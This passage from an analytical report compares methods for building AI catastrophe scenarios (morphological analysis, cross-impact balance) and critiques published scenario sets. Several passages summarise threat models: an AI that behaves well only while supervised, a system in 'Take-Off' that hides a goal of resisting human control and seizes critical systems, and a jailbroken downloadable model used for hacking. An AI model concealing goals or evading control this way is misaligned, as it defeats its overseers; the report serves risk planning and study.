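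Timing suits Korinek's purpose, because a finance ministry needs to know how soon to change its taxes and safety nets. But his single axis combines timing with the question of whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. Business as usual, the slowest scenario, assumes there is no limit, so displaced workers can keep moving to harder jobs. The other two scenarios assume that there is a limit and that machines will reach it.

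A more detailed set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four trajectories without assigning them probabilities. The task lengths in the table are the time a human expert would need for software work that an AI system completes successfully half the time.

| Trajectory | The best AI systems in 2030 | Length of software tasks | Historical comparison |
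|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025, with heavy human support | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work with high autonomy within limits set by people | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people on most or all cognitive tasks | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

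The evidence behind these trajectories ends in October 2025. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the four-hour ceiling in the first row is out of date.

Hobbs and colleagues set out to describe capabilities, so ordering their trajectories by speed makes sense, but the ordering reveals little about how things go wrong. Continued progress is compatible with four of the five stories in the running example, including the engineered pandemic and gradual disempowerment, which need almost entirely different defences. The trajectories don't specify what goals the systems have, who controls them or how well society could cope with a failure.

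The same speed of progress can also have different causes. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could stall because of technical limits, a loss of investment, public caution or government policy. If governments have stopped it, they evidently have some power over developers, but progress might resume quickly if their controls fail. Developers may still be competing as hard as ever if the cause is technical limits. Companies go on adopting existing systems in this trajectory, so society could become steadily more dependent on AI even though the technology isn't improving.

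The eight variants that accompany the trajectories are more helpful here, because they change *which* capabilities improve. In the "Digital-Only AI" variant, systems become very good at office work but remain poor at physical tasks. The production web could hardly take its final form in that world, since its factories and mines would still need human workers, but poor physical skills wouldn't hinder the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A planner learns more about these two dangers from that variant than from knowing that overall progress was fast.

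The OECD reasonably presents the set as a baseline for analysing future developments and their potential impacts. The trajectories could form one side of a grid, roughly as the RCPs do for climate, with storylines about developers, governments and society on the other.

### Two axes, and several

The most common way to use two variables is a 2x2 grid, which combines two extremes of each to produce four scenarios. A grid can also use more than two values per variable. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. This gives nine scenarios and separates futures that have the same timeline but differ in how hard it is to make AI safe.

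A grid of this size is easy to explain and remember, but everything outside the two variables has to stay constant or follow from them. SRES had to split A1 because energy technology did neither. In the nine-cell grid for AI, the number of developers would cause the same problem.

Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, used more variables to study a much narrower question: whether European competition law could remain effective as AI developed. Four variables have three values each: the input that matters most for progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of actors. A fifth, with six values, covers whether the actors are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together these give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

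Nobody could assess 486 worlds by hand, so Hua and Belfield took the variables one at a time. Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), an earlier version of their analysis with six variables, illustrates the method. Other things being equal, faster development weakens enforcement because competitors may have left the market before a case ends. A single dominant developer may make enforcement easier because its market power is easier to prove. A state, or a company closely tied to one, may escape the law by claiming sovereign immunity.

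Each judgement is reasonable if the other variables stay the same, but they rarely do. If the single dominant developer is a state, the regulator could easily prove the developer's market power and still have no case, so the advantage of facing only one developer disappears. Separate judgements also don't show how to combine one favourable value with two unfavourable ones.

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly through combinations of about four to six variables at most, depending on how many values each has. Some AI projects have used many more variables and relied on software to sort the results. Each variable a planner can safely leave out therefore saves a lot of work.

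### Four tests for a variable

*It changes a decision.* For each value of a variable, the planner should ask whether the best option would change. Hua and Belfield's variable, which input matters most to AI progress, does well on this test because the remedy depends on it. If the input is computing power, a regulator can measure a company's share and order it to transfer some to a rival. If it is skilled staff or data, this remedy is harder to use, because staff might leave and transferring data raises privacy problems.

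The scenarios should vary factors that are uncertain. Some important facts are nearly settled over the period in question, and these belong in the background of every scenario. For example, Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven emission scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030, because policies and power stations take time to change. A planner concerned only with the next few years would gain little from varying emissions.

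*It is not a consequence of another variable.* Investment and computing power help to determine how fast AI improves, so a set that varied all three independently would count the same uncertainty more than once. The SSPs leave out emissions for a similar reason, since models calculate emissions from population, growth and technology. One check is to fix all the other variables and see whether the remaining one can still take each of its values. In the running example, the source of harm only partly passes this check. If alignment is adequate, AI systems should not pursue goals of their own, but harm could still come from people deliberately misusing AI or from no single actor. Those two possibilities need different defences, so the variable is worth keeping.

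The difficulty of prevention and the difficulty of containment fail this test completely, as do the two challenges behind the SSPs, because all four are consequences of everything else in a scenario. Planners should build scenarios from the causes and use these consequences to check that the set is varied enough.

*People can observe it.* A government that has prepared for several futures needs to know which one it is in. Korinek recommends watching technical benchmarks, investment, the spread of AI through the economy and, later, wages and productivity. Counting the leading developers is also fairly easy, at least while they sell their products openly.

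Alignment does badly on this last test. In Cotra's story, the model behaves well because it is being supervised, so good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that a system is aligned. But few variables matter more to the decision, so dropping alignment would make the set much less useful, even though it would be easier to monitor. A planner has to keep it and give extra weight to options that would still work if everyone were wrong about whether a system is aligned.

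## Generating combinations and discarding the contradictory ones

A planner who has settled on the variables can build a scenario by choosing one value for each. In morphological analysis, the planner lists every combination of values, then removes those that contain a contradictory pair. Starting from the full list helps because writing up the first combinations that come to mind will probably reproduce familiar stories.

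*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) traces the method to Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist, who designed it for problems with many dimensions that resist measurement. The paper takes the check on pairs, called cross-consistency assessment, from Tom Ritchey's later work.

### From 48 combinations to 30

In the running example, the source of harm has three values and each of the other four variables has two. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, and the five coded stories cover five of them.

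Checking 48 worlds one at a time is tedious but possible. Every new two-valued variable doubles the list, so this soon becomes impossible. Judging pairs of values avoids having to check each world. If two values can't occur together, every combination that contains both can be discarded.

As variables are added, the number of pairs of values from different variables grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. The running example is so small that it happens to have 48 of each. A sixth variable with two values, such as whether people could still switch off the AI they depend on, would double the combinations to 96 but raise the pairs only to 70. Hua and Belfield's study of competition law has 486 combinations but only 126 pairs.

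For each pair, the judge looks for one believable world that contains both values. The judge keeps the pair of a sharp gain and several leading developers because Critch's "flash economy" combines them, though one might expect a sharp gain to put one developer far ahead. The judge also keeps the seemingly odd pair of one leading developer and harm from no single actor, because thousands of firms could rent that developer's systems and compete with one another until nobody is in control.

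The first pair to discard is "adequate alignment" and "AI systems pursuing their own goals." The other three variables have two values each, so this pair appears in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Removing them leaves 40.

This is almost a logical contradiction, but the example's definition of adequate alignment covers only the *strongest* systems, so an older, weaker system could still escape its operators and do a great deal of damage. A planner who worries about that can extend the definition to every system capable of causing a catastrophe, and the exclusion then follows from the definition.

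The other excluded pair is a sharp capability gain with binding limits. The argument is that a world that restricts its most capable systems shouldn't see capabilities leap ahead. Twelve combinations contain this pair, but two of them were already removed because they also combine adequate alignment with AI systems pursuing their own goals. Removing the other ten leaves 30.

Here the exclusion is only a contestable judgement about likelihood. Kilian and colleagues describe a "compute overhang", in which a new algorithm makes far better use of existing computing power. A treaty that capped the size of new training runs might do nothing to stop it. A government could also cheat. Or the leap could come first and frighten governments into signing, which the method can't rule out because a combination doesn't specify when each event happens.

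The exclusion also halves the number of combinations with binding limits, from 20 of the original 40 to ten of the remaining 30, and all ten have gradual progress. The missing ones include a treaty broken by a secret project that suddenly succeeds, which anyone relying on a treaty would surely want to think through.

The example keeps the exclusion anyway, for simplicity. In a real project, the planner should list pairs that can't occur separately from pairs that merely seem unlikely, and record a reason for each. Then, if a new algorithm or a well-argued objection undermines the exclusion, the planner can restore the ten combinations without redoing the rest.

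The published stories should also survive the rules. All five do, which leaves 25 combinations that none of them covers. If a rule had deleted the production web, for example, either the rule or the coding of that story would have needed rechecking.

### How three AI projects shortened their lists

Three projects have applied some version of this method to AI. The UK's Government Office for Science built a set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built another between August 2024 and April 2025. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey compiled the largest list.

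| | GO-Science, 2023 | Centre for Future Generations | Kilian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Values per variable | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Combinations | 32 | 512 | 15,116,544 |
| Left after exclusions | 13 | 210, applying its published rules | No exclusion of whole combinations |
| Final scenarios | 5 | 5, with several endings | 4 |

GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which it admitted was unrealistic but necessary to keep the list short. The team checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 combinations to choose five that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting".

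GO-Science's account of its method doesn't list the pairs of values it rejected. With five two-valued variables, forbidding one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so if the team removed 19 by forbidding pairs, it must have forbidden at least three. A reader who thinks one of those pairs could occur can't tell which combinations to put back.

The Centre for Future Generations is far more open about this. It began with 25 parameters (its published lists contain 22) and kept nine that it considered relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. Each is a yes-or-no question with a definition. Automated AI research, for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. The team then discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four rules:

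| Excluded combination | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no method for aligning very capable systems | Alignment matters less when AI is weaker |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China, and no multilateral agreement | These can't all be true |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, and inadequate guardrails against misuse | Worlds with misuse are more relevant to policy |
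| An escalating race between the US and China, and no automated AI research | Governments wouldn't race without it |

Two of the rules don't match the explanations around them. One excludes scenarios that combine a narrow US lead with an American front-runner a year ahead of everybody. The Centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year over the leading Chinese developer, so the two contradict each other. But when the team justifies the rule, it describes a narrow lead as at least a year, which would be compatible with such a front-runner.

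The rule about downloadable models is the wrong way round. The team says it dropped worlds in which such models are *not* misused on a large scale, to concentrate on those in which they are. But the rule as printed removes the worlds with inadequate guardrails, where large-scale misuse is most likely. This looks like a slip in writing up the method, because applying the printed rule would delete one of the published endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the full story of that ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", in which a group of researchers breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model and criminals use it for a wave of hacking.

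Discarding a world as irrelevant raises a different problem. The team may well be right that alignment matters less if AI never automates its own research, but that is a reason to merge the two alignment values in those worlds. Deleting the worlds where alignment is unsolved leaves only those where progress is slow and yet somebody has found a reliable way to align systems too capable for humans to check, which seem the less likely half. It also removes any slow catastrophe in which misaligned systems of moderate ability spread through the economy.

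The rule about the arms race is a judgement about likelihood, like the running example's rule about treaties. Governments might race because they expect AI to automate research soon, or because they wrongly believe that a rival's AI has already done so. Martin's story of a war between the United States and China doesn't seem to depend on automated research.

*The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary for policymakers, says its scenarios were chosen "not only for plausibility" but also as varied starting points for planning. That is a good aim, but once a scenario is dropped from the list, readers can easily take its absence as a sign that it couldn't happen.

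The four rules leave 210 combinations, so most of the reduction came later, when the team grouped these into ten narratives. The team discussed drafts with a panel of 20 experts and revised the stories as the news changed. For example, it first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after some experts described a long standoff instead, it wrote both endings.

### Averaging in place of judging

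Kilian and colleagues had far too many combinations to narrow down by discussion. Their 14 variables include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the kind of developer that gets there first and the strength of international governance. They count 47 values across the variables, although their printed calculation of the number of combinations uses 46. They asked specialists to rate each value separately, and received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found hard to judge.

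They then paired the values and averaged each pair's likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 0.51 and a moderate, competitive transition 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. A clustering algorithm sorted pairs with similar scores into four groups, and each group became the basis of a scenario. They never assembled a complete combination and checked whether it made sense.

Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions can't show whether they contradict each other. The probability that both happen can't be higher than the probability of the less likely one, so 0.53 isn't the probability of the combination. Worse, a pair that hardly fits together can score as well as one that fits perfectly. A slow transition, defined as taking decades or longer, had a likelihood of 0.33. Averaging it with the arrival of advanced AI in over 40 years (0.43) gives 0.38, and averaging it with arrival in under 20 years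 (0.42) gives almost the same score.

The paper does include a step for removing inconsistent pairs, but its only example of such a pair is a value paired with itself. The step seems to have removed little else. The final model used 1,120 pairs, and values from different variables form 1,119 pairs if we include a fifteenth group from the appendix, which has three values for forms of superintelligence.

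One of the four scenarios, "Shadow Intelligent Networks", combines two different values of the same variable. Advanced AI emerges from a widely distributed network of agents, but it is also multipolar, which in the paper's definitions means that only leading companies in several countries have it. Applying the method's first rule, one value per variable, would have ruled out this combination.

The survey's correlations can still help a working group choose which pairs to examine first. For example, respondents who thought a fast transition likely tended to rate a timeline of over 40 years as unlikely. The group would then have to decide whether the two values conflict or the respondents simply held similar opinions about AI.

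### Which catastrophes the finished sets can describe

A consistent set of scenarios can still be of little use for planning against catastrophe if it doesn't separate takeover by misaligned systems from deliberate misuse, or from harm that no single actor causes.

The UK set has become worse at keeping different risks separate. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaces the original five uncertainties with six, each scored from 1 to 5. One of them, "Security", covers both whether AI systems stay under human control and how much harm malicious people do with them. A score of 1 means that both problems are severe, and a score of 5 means that neither is. No score fits a world in which AI systems stay under human control but someone uses one to engineer a pandemic.

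The written narratives partly make up for this. In "Transformation Economy", which scores 4, AI systems generally do what their operators intend while serious misuse continues. But a reader who compares only the scores will miss the distinction. The 2023 set separated the two problems, putting alignment under safety and misuse under the level of use, although its description of the two extremes of use didn't mention misuse.

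Only one of the five scenarios from 2026, "Take-Off", centres on misaligned systems. In it, the leading AI system picked up a goal of resisting human control during its training. It hides this goal and gains control of critical systems because governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings. "Open Frontier" mentions that operators occasionally lose control of a system, but most of its trouble comes from hackers and hostile states. "Transformation Economy" touches on gradual disempowerment, since people override AI less and less.

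GO-Science wrote the scenarios for every government department, from health to defence, so it reasonably spent much of the set on jobs and growth. Someone planning for an AI takeover would need several versions of "Take-Off", with different numbers of developers and different chances of stopping the system.

The Centre for Future Generations uses separate parameters for misuse and alignment, and its endings cover more kinds of disaster. These include AI systems trying to consolidate power, a war over Taiwan, and a handful of companies growing too powerful for governments to challenge. Another ending, "Unstable Pause", begins with a slowdown after a major AI incident, but competition then pushes developers back towards larger training runs. This is close to the story of a failing agreement that the running example lacked.

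The nine parameters do not capture the slow loss of human influence well. The team dropped the spread of AI through society and the loss of jobs as parameters because it saw both as consequences of other things. It also dropped a sudden take-off because it saw the main effect as making misalignment more likely. However, how far people come to rely on AI is central to gradual disempowerment. Two worlds with equally capable systems could differ greatly in this respect, and the nine parameters would not distinguish them.

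Kilian and colleagues' set of four scenarios covers the widest range of dangers for its size. Cyberattacks dominate "Balancing Act", and companies outgrow governments in "Accelerating Change". The main risk is systems with the wrong goals in "Shadow Intelligent Networks" and a system that seeks power during an arms race in "Emergence". But sorting by likelihood and impact ties each danger to one kind of world. Deliberate misuse is the main danger only in "Balancing Act", where AI stays weak and advanced systems are more than 40 years away. More than 1.2 million of the original combinations pair misuse with human-level AI, but none of the four scenarios is built on that pairing.

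### Revising a set without listing the combinations again

GO-Science writes that its 2026 scenarios use the same method as the earlier ones, but the only pruning and voting it describes took place in 2023. Six variables with two extremes each make 64 combinations, and using all five points on every scale makes 15,625. The chapter on method gives no new count. For 2026, the team redrew the scales, rewrote the scenarios and took them through workshops and peer review. A table at the end matches most of the new scenarios to their closest predecessors.

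That saves work, and the variables had changed only a little. The revision also filled a gap in the 2023 set, where none of the five final scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for cooperation, even though half of the 32 combinations had the more cooperative outcome for world politics. This was partly because GO-Science had deliberately left out largely favourable futures. In the new scenario "Augmented Growth", allies agree on safety standards for the most capable systems.

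But the 2026 set has a new gap, because it includes no world in which anybody can download an extremely capable model. An engineered pandemic would probably be hardest to prevent in such a world. The 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had the top score for both capability and open access, but a score of only 2 for use. GO-Science merged it into "Take-Off", where adoption is high and a partnership between the US government and American companies controls access. The only 2026 scenario with very open access, "Open Frontier", has the lowest capability score.

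The set also omits a world where AI is very capable but people make little use of it, a possibility that GO-Science mentions among the limitations. Marking the five scenarios on a list of the 64 combinations would have revealed both gaps in a few minutes.

Any change to a finished scenario also needs a smaller check. When an editor lowers a score for safety or raises one for adoption, they need to test the new value against each of the scenario's other values, because the original pruning didn't cover that combination. With six variables, this means checking five pairs.

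### Conflicts that a list of pairs can't record

Some contradictions appear only when three values are combined. The Centre's front-runner rule, for example, excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow gap between American and Chinese developers, and no multilateral agreement. With an agreement, the front-runner could be an international consortium, with American and Chinese developers close together behind it. Without one, the team assumes that the front-runner must be a national developer, which makes the narrow gap hard to explain. Any two of these values can occur together, so a check on pairs would have missed the contradiction.

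Listening for the word "if" while judging the pairs is more practical than testing every group of three values. Nine yes-or-no parameters have 144 pairs but 672 groups of three, which is more than the 512 full combinations. When somebody says that two values could occur together only if there were a treaty, the rule should include the treaty.

A harder problem is that most connections between variables are tendencies. GO-Science's 2026 report lists many of them. Rapid gains in capability tend to reduce security because safety measures lag behind. International cooperation tends to improve security, but poor security can push governments to cooperate, as it does in "Augmented Growth" after a series of dangerous incidents.

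A pair is either forbidden or allowed, so this method can't express that two conditions only tend not to occur together. Forbidding high capability with good security would delete "Augmented Growth" along with many less believable worlds. But if such pairs are allowed, a combination that goes against four or five tendencies counts the same as one whose parts all reinforce each other. The 30 combinations that survive in the running example probably include some of both kinds.

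## Checking whether a combination would sustain itself

Suppose AI developers have stopped racing one another but still spend very little on safety. These two conditions don't contradict each other, so morphological analysis would keep the combination, but it probably wouldn't last. A developer that skimps on safety can release its systems sooner, so its rivals would hurry to keep up, and the race would soon resume.

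Cross-impact balance finds the combinations that would last. Experts score how strongly each value of a variable promotes or hinders the values of the other variables, and the planner keeps a combination only if its parts support one another. Gordon and Hayward introduced the general idea, cross-impact analysis, in 1968, and critics complained that it based complex calculations on expert opinion. Weimer-Jehle developed a version in 2001 that needs nothing harder than addition, published it in detail in 2006, and describes it in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009).

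### From scores to survivors

Scores usually run from -3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. Experts should score only direct influences. For example, a race may cause accidents partly by lowering safety effort, but the method already counts that effect through the scores for safety effort. The race's own score for accidents should cover only direct effects, such as rushed releases.

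This example has three variables: the race between developers (intense or restrained), safety effort (low or high), and whether there has been a visible AI accident (yes or no). The scores are illustrative.

| Source | Effect on intense race | Effect on low safety effort | Effect on accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | | +2 | +1 |
| Low safety effort | +2 | | +2 |
| Accident | -1 | -1 | |

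Each alternative gets the opposite score, so an intense race gives high safety effort -2. *Exploring "big picture" scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, a study of the Red River Basin, calls it good practice for the scores one value gives to the alternatives of another variable to add up to zero. The example also assumes that the opposite source value reverses every sign, so a restrained race gives low safety effort -2 and high safety effort +2.

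To test a combination, the planner adds up the scores that each chosen value receives from the chosen values of the other variables, and does the same for its alternatives. The combination sustains itself if every chosen value has the highest total within its variable or ties for the highest. One example combines an intense race, low safety effort and an accident. The intense race receives +2 from low safety effort and -1 from the accident, for a total of +1, while a restrained race totals -1. Low safety effort also totals +1 and the accident totals +3. All three score higher than their alternatives, so the combination passes.

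The next table gives the totals for the chosen values in all eight combinations. A negative total means that the alternative would win.

| Race | Safety effort | Accident | Race total | Safety total | Accident total | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Low | Yes | +1 | +1 | +3 | Yes |
| Intense | Low | No | +3 | +3 | -3 | No |
| Intense | High | Yes | -3 | -1 | -1 | No |
| Intense | High | No | -1 | -3 | +1 | No |
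| Restrained | Low | Yes | -1 | -3 | +1 | No |
| Restrained | Low | No | -3 | -1 | -1 | No |
| Restrained | High | Yes | +3 | +3 | -3 | No |
| Restrained | High | No | +1 | +1 | +3 | Yes |

A check on pairs would have kept all eight combinations, because we can easily imagine a world with any two of these values. Cross-impact balance keeps only two combinations. In one, racing and neglect of safety reinforce each other despite the accidents. In the other, restraint and safety work reinforce each other, and there are no accidents.

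The second survivor is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the first. Weimer-Jehle proves that when every score has a mirror image, as here, the mirror image of a surviving combination must also survive. Once the dangerous world proved self-sustaining, the planner was certain to find that the safe one was too, whatever the facts about restraint.

With more variables, the method can also reveal indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations would sustain themselves. Tom and Ray, two of the five, share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

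Weimer-Jehle shows that the method, although it adds up scores, can in principle represent any rule whose conditions matter only in combination, such as the Centre for Future Generations' three-part rule about front-runners. It may need helper variables to do so.

### How much depends on one judgement

Suppose experts decide that an accident pushes developers towards restraint and safety with a strength of 3 rather than 1. The intense race now scores +2 from low safety effort and -3 from the accident, a total of -1, so the dangerous combination no longer sustains itself. If the scores for "no accident" stay the same, only the safe combination still sustains itself.

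If the scores for "no accident" also change to mirror those for an accident, a quiet period encourages racing as strongly as an accident discourages it. The safe combination then fails too, so no combination sustains itself. For such cases, Weimer-Jehle's procedure is to switch each losing value to the winning one, recalculate and repeat. Here it produces a loop in which an accident makes developers hold back and invest in safety, the accidents stop, the developers relax and start racing again, and another accident follows. This is a believable history, similar to the Centre for Future Generations' "Unstable Pause", but a planner who looked only at the list of self-sustaining combinations would miss it.

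The threshold is a score of 2, where the totals tie. The dangerous world sustains itself as long as an accident restrains the race no more than low safety effort drives it, and raises safety effort no more than the race lowers it. Informed people could easily disagree about an accident's effects. A government might respond with strict rules, or it might blame a foreign rival and tell its own developers to speed up. In the second case, the accident's score for an intense race would be positive, and the dangerous world would be more stable than it is under the table's scores.

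### What the method found in climate scenarios

In *Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes testing the IPCC's SRES scenarios for her 2010 doctorate. The IPCC had presented the scenarios as equally plausible, but she found that they varied in consistency. Some described trends that reinforce themselves, and others described unstable worlds that would change into something else. The scenarios with the lowest emissions, called A1T, became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy did more to promote clean energy.

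Schweizer's most important finding was that highly carbon-intensive worlds, which SRES had mostly left out, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed individual scores. Some of them might have emissions above anything in SRES. She points out that actual emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, but this is only weak support because the observations she cites date from 2006 to 2008, before she finished. The test also showed only that such a world would sustain itself, not that it was likely.

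Climate researchers then tried the method on the SSPs while the storylines were still in development. They asked 74 experts which features of society most affect how hard it is to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and 25 replied in time. They drew 13 variables from the answers, including income per person, extreme poverty and quality of governance. Each variable had three possible values, which gave 1,594,323 combinations.

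Nineteen experts supplied the 1,404 scores, each answering only for their own field. For each pair of values, the researchers asked them whether the first would make the second more or less likely, and how strongly, if they knew nothing else about the world. Each workshop participant completed 108 scores within an hour.

The researchers allowed some inconsistency. They ranked the combinations by their worst shortfall, meaning how far the least supported value trailed its best alternative. They kept the best 1,000, whose shortfalls ranged from 0 to 9, compared with 93 or more for the least consistent combinations. They then sorted those 1,000 by how hard each society would find mitigation and adaptation.

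All five regions of the SSP framework contained some of these combinations, but the two difficulties roughly matched in 850 of the 1,000. The other 150 fell in the mixed cases, SSP4 and SSP5. This doesn't make the mixed cases only 15% likely, because the count depends on how the researchers divided the variables into values and where they drew the boundaries. But it suggests that planners who use only the most consistent combinations could easily end up with few or no mixed worlds.

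Governance mattered a great deal. Where it was poor, adaptation was hard, even in worlds where emissions were easy to cut. The result for SSP5 was less convincing. The test produced a world of mostly continuing trends rather than the rapid growth in the published storyline, and weak innovation kept its carbon emissions high. The researchers acknowledged that some of this world's features were left over from sorting the other worlds.

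### Are the scores too subjective?

The scores are opinions, and a different group of experts would give different ones. Scenarios picked by intuition also depend on the planner's opinions, but those are harder to find and so harder to dispute.

Experts don't have to agree on exactly how strong a 3 is. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which combinations sustain themselves, and neither does multiplying only the scores that one variable receives. Only the relative strength of the influences on each variable matters, and people may find that easier to judge.

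A planner can also change the scores to test how much the result depends on them. In the race example, changing any one of the six scores by one point leaves both surviving combinations in place. Changing one of the four scores for what drives the race and safety effort by two points can remove the dangerous world, but changing either of the two scores for what causes accidents by two points doesn't affect the result. A working group with limited time would therefore do best to discuss how developers respond to accidents and to each other.

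The SSP researchers tested for disagreement by splitting their experts' scores into two panels. Both panels' results linked poor governance with difficult adaptation. In the first panel's results, a society could be highly innovative and cut its emissions easily while adaptation stayed hard, but the second panel's results did not show this pattern. A planner could reasonably rely on the governance finding and treat the innovation finding as an open question.

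None of these tests can detect a mistake that all the experts share, or a variable that nobody thought to include.

### Scores from simulated experts

Collecting well over a thousand scores takes time and money. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a language model supply them instead. A single Gemini model played five experts on Germany's energy transition, in fields ranging from regulation to public attitudes. They instructed it to have the experts argue, note dissent, and then agree on one answer for each item.

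The simulated panel chose 15 variables with three values each, which required 1,890 scores, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A program then simulated 10,000 pathways to 2050, drawing scores at random from ranges that were wider where confidence was low. The share of pathways in line with net-zero emissions grew over time. Ross and Ross say the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. They kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up the panel's stated reason for a score, which is rarely possible after a workshop with real people.

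There are still good reasons to doubt the scores. Ross and Ross report no comparison with scores from human experts. All five simulated experts are the same model, so they probably make the same errors, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. The model also supplies the confidence levels, so if it is overconfident, the random draws will vary too little and the results will look more reliable than they are.

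Ross's (2026) follow-up, *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, shows how much the treatment of uncertainty can matter. It uses the same data but lets the scores vary more widely in later periods. Of 500 simulated pathways, 14 (2.8%) ended with high emissions, an outcome whose share stayed near zero in most of the other simulations. Someone who relied on the central scores might have left it out. But the 2.8% is not a reliable probability. Ross calls many of the settings conventional or illustrative, and warns that simulations of this type are structured judgement, unsuitable as a quantitative basis for policy.

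A language model used to score the causes of an AI catastrophe has probably learned from the published catastrophe stories, so it could easily repeat what they have in common, including their omission of treaties. Its scores might still serve as a quick first draft for human experts to criticize.

### Using it for AI catastrophe

Researchers have applied cross-impact balance in more than 100 studies, according to *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, but apparently no published study applies it to AI catastrophe. The nearest thing is a recommendation in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) that companies trying to build AGI use cross-impact analysis, the wider family of methods, before important decisions such as releasing a new model. The paper also reports finding no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial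 Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) takes a different approach, mapping the causes of a catastrophe with diagrams that can include probabilities.

Scoring would not take much effort. This report's five-variable example would need 96 scores, fewer than the climate experts gave in an hour. Deciding which influences to include would be harder.

Influences that work against a catastrophe are especially easy to leave out. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that in the gradual scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes the danger worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, governments have steered them, and countries have adopted them at different speeds.

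In the race example, leaving out social reactions would set the accident's effects on the race and on safety effort to zero. The totals for an intense race and low safety effort would rise from +1 to +2, so the dangerous world would look more stable only because nobody in it responded to accidents.

People may also react before anything has gone wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Expecting very powerful AI could cause serious upheaval even if the technology never arrived. The example can't represent this because the developers in it react only to accidents that have already happened. A fuller version would need a variable for public alarm.

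The criticism is persuasive about what the scenarios leave out, but it doesn't show that the reactions would be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, or that they would all help. One of the paper's own cases is the Manhattan Project, whose success drew more government money into science with military uses. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that people lose their leverage as the economy stops needing their work, so protest might succeed early and fail later. Expressing that change requires a conditional score instead of a fixed one. Ross and Ross' simulated panel had a rule that strengthened one influence when two conditions were met, and a similar rule could weaken the effect of public opinion once automation had gone far enough.

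A more basic difficulty is that catastrophes may happen under combinations that don't last. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a poor fit for risk assessment, where an estimate may overstate the danger but shouldn't understate it. Discarding every unstable combination could easily understate it. For example, a combination of an intense race, low safety effort and no accident so far fails the test because the scores point strongly to an accident. But that combination could describe the years just before a disaster, when prevention is still possible. A planner should list such combinations separately, mark them as temporary, and note what each would probably turn into.

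## Selecting a few scenarios from many

The check on pairs left 30 combinations in the running example, and in a larger project it can easily leave thousands. Planners usually write up only three to five. GO-Science let experts vote on its final five, but a vote doesn't guarantee that the chosen scenarios cover different dangers or test anyone's plans. A planner can instead pick the scenarios that differ most from one another, or look for futures in which a particular plan fails.

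### Picking scenarios that differ

The simplest way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to count the variables on which they differ. In the running example, the distance ranges from 0 to 5. The production web and gradual disempowerment are 1 apart, because they differ only in alignment. Single-system takeover and the engineered pandemic are 4 apart, because they share only the lack of binding limits. The average distance over all ten pairs of the five published stories is 2.2.

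A planner who picks three scenarios from the full 30 can do better. In each of the two sets below, any two scenarios differ on at least three variables, and no set of three has a higher minimum.

| Set | Capability gain | Alignment | Leading developers | Source of harm | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sharp | inadequate | one | AI systems pursuing their own goals | no |
| A | gradual | inadequate | several | no single actor | no |
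| A | gradual | adequate | several | people using AI deliberately | yes |
| B | sharp | inadequate | one | AI systems pursuing their own goals | no |
| B | gradual | adequate | one | people using AI deliberately | yes |
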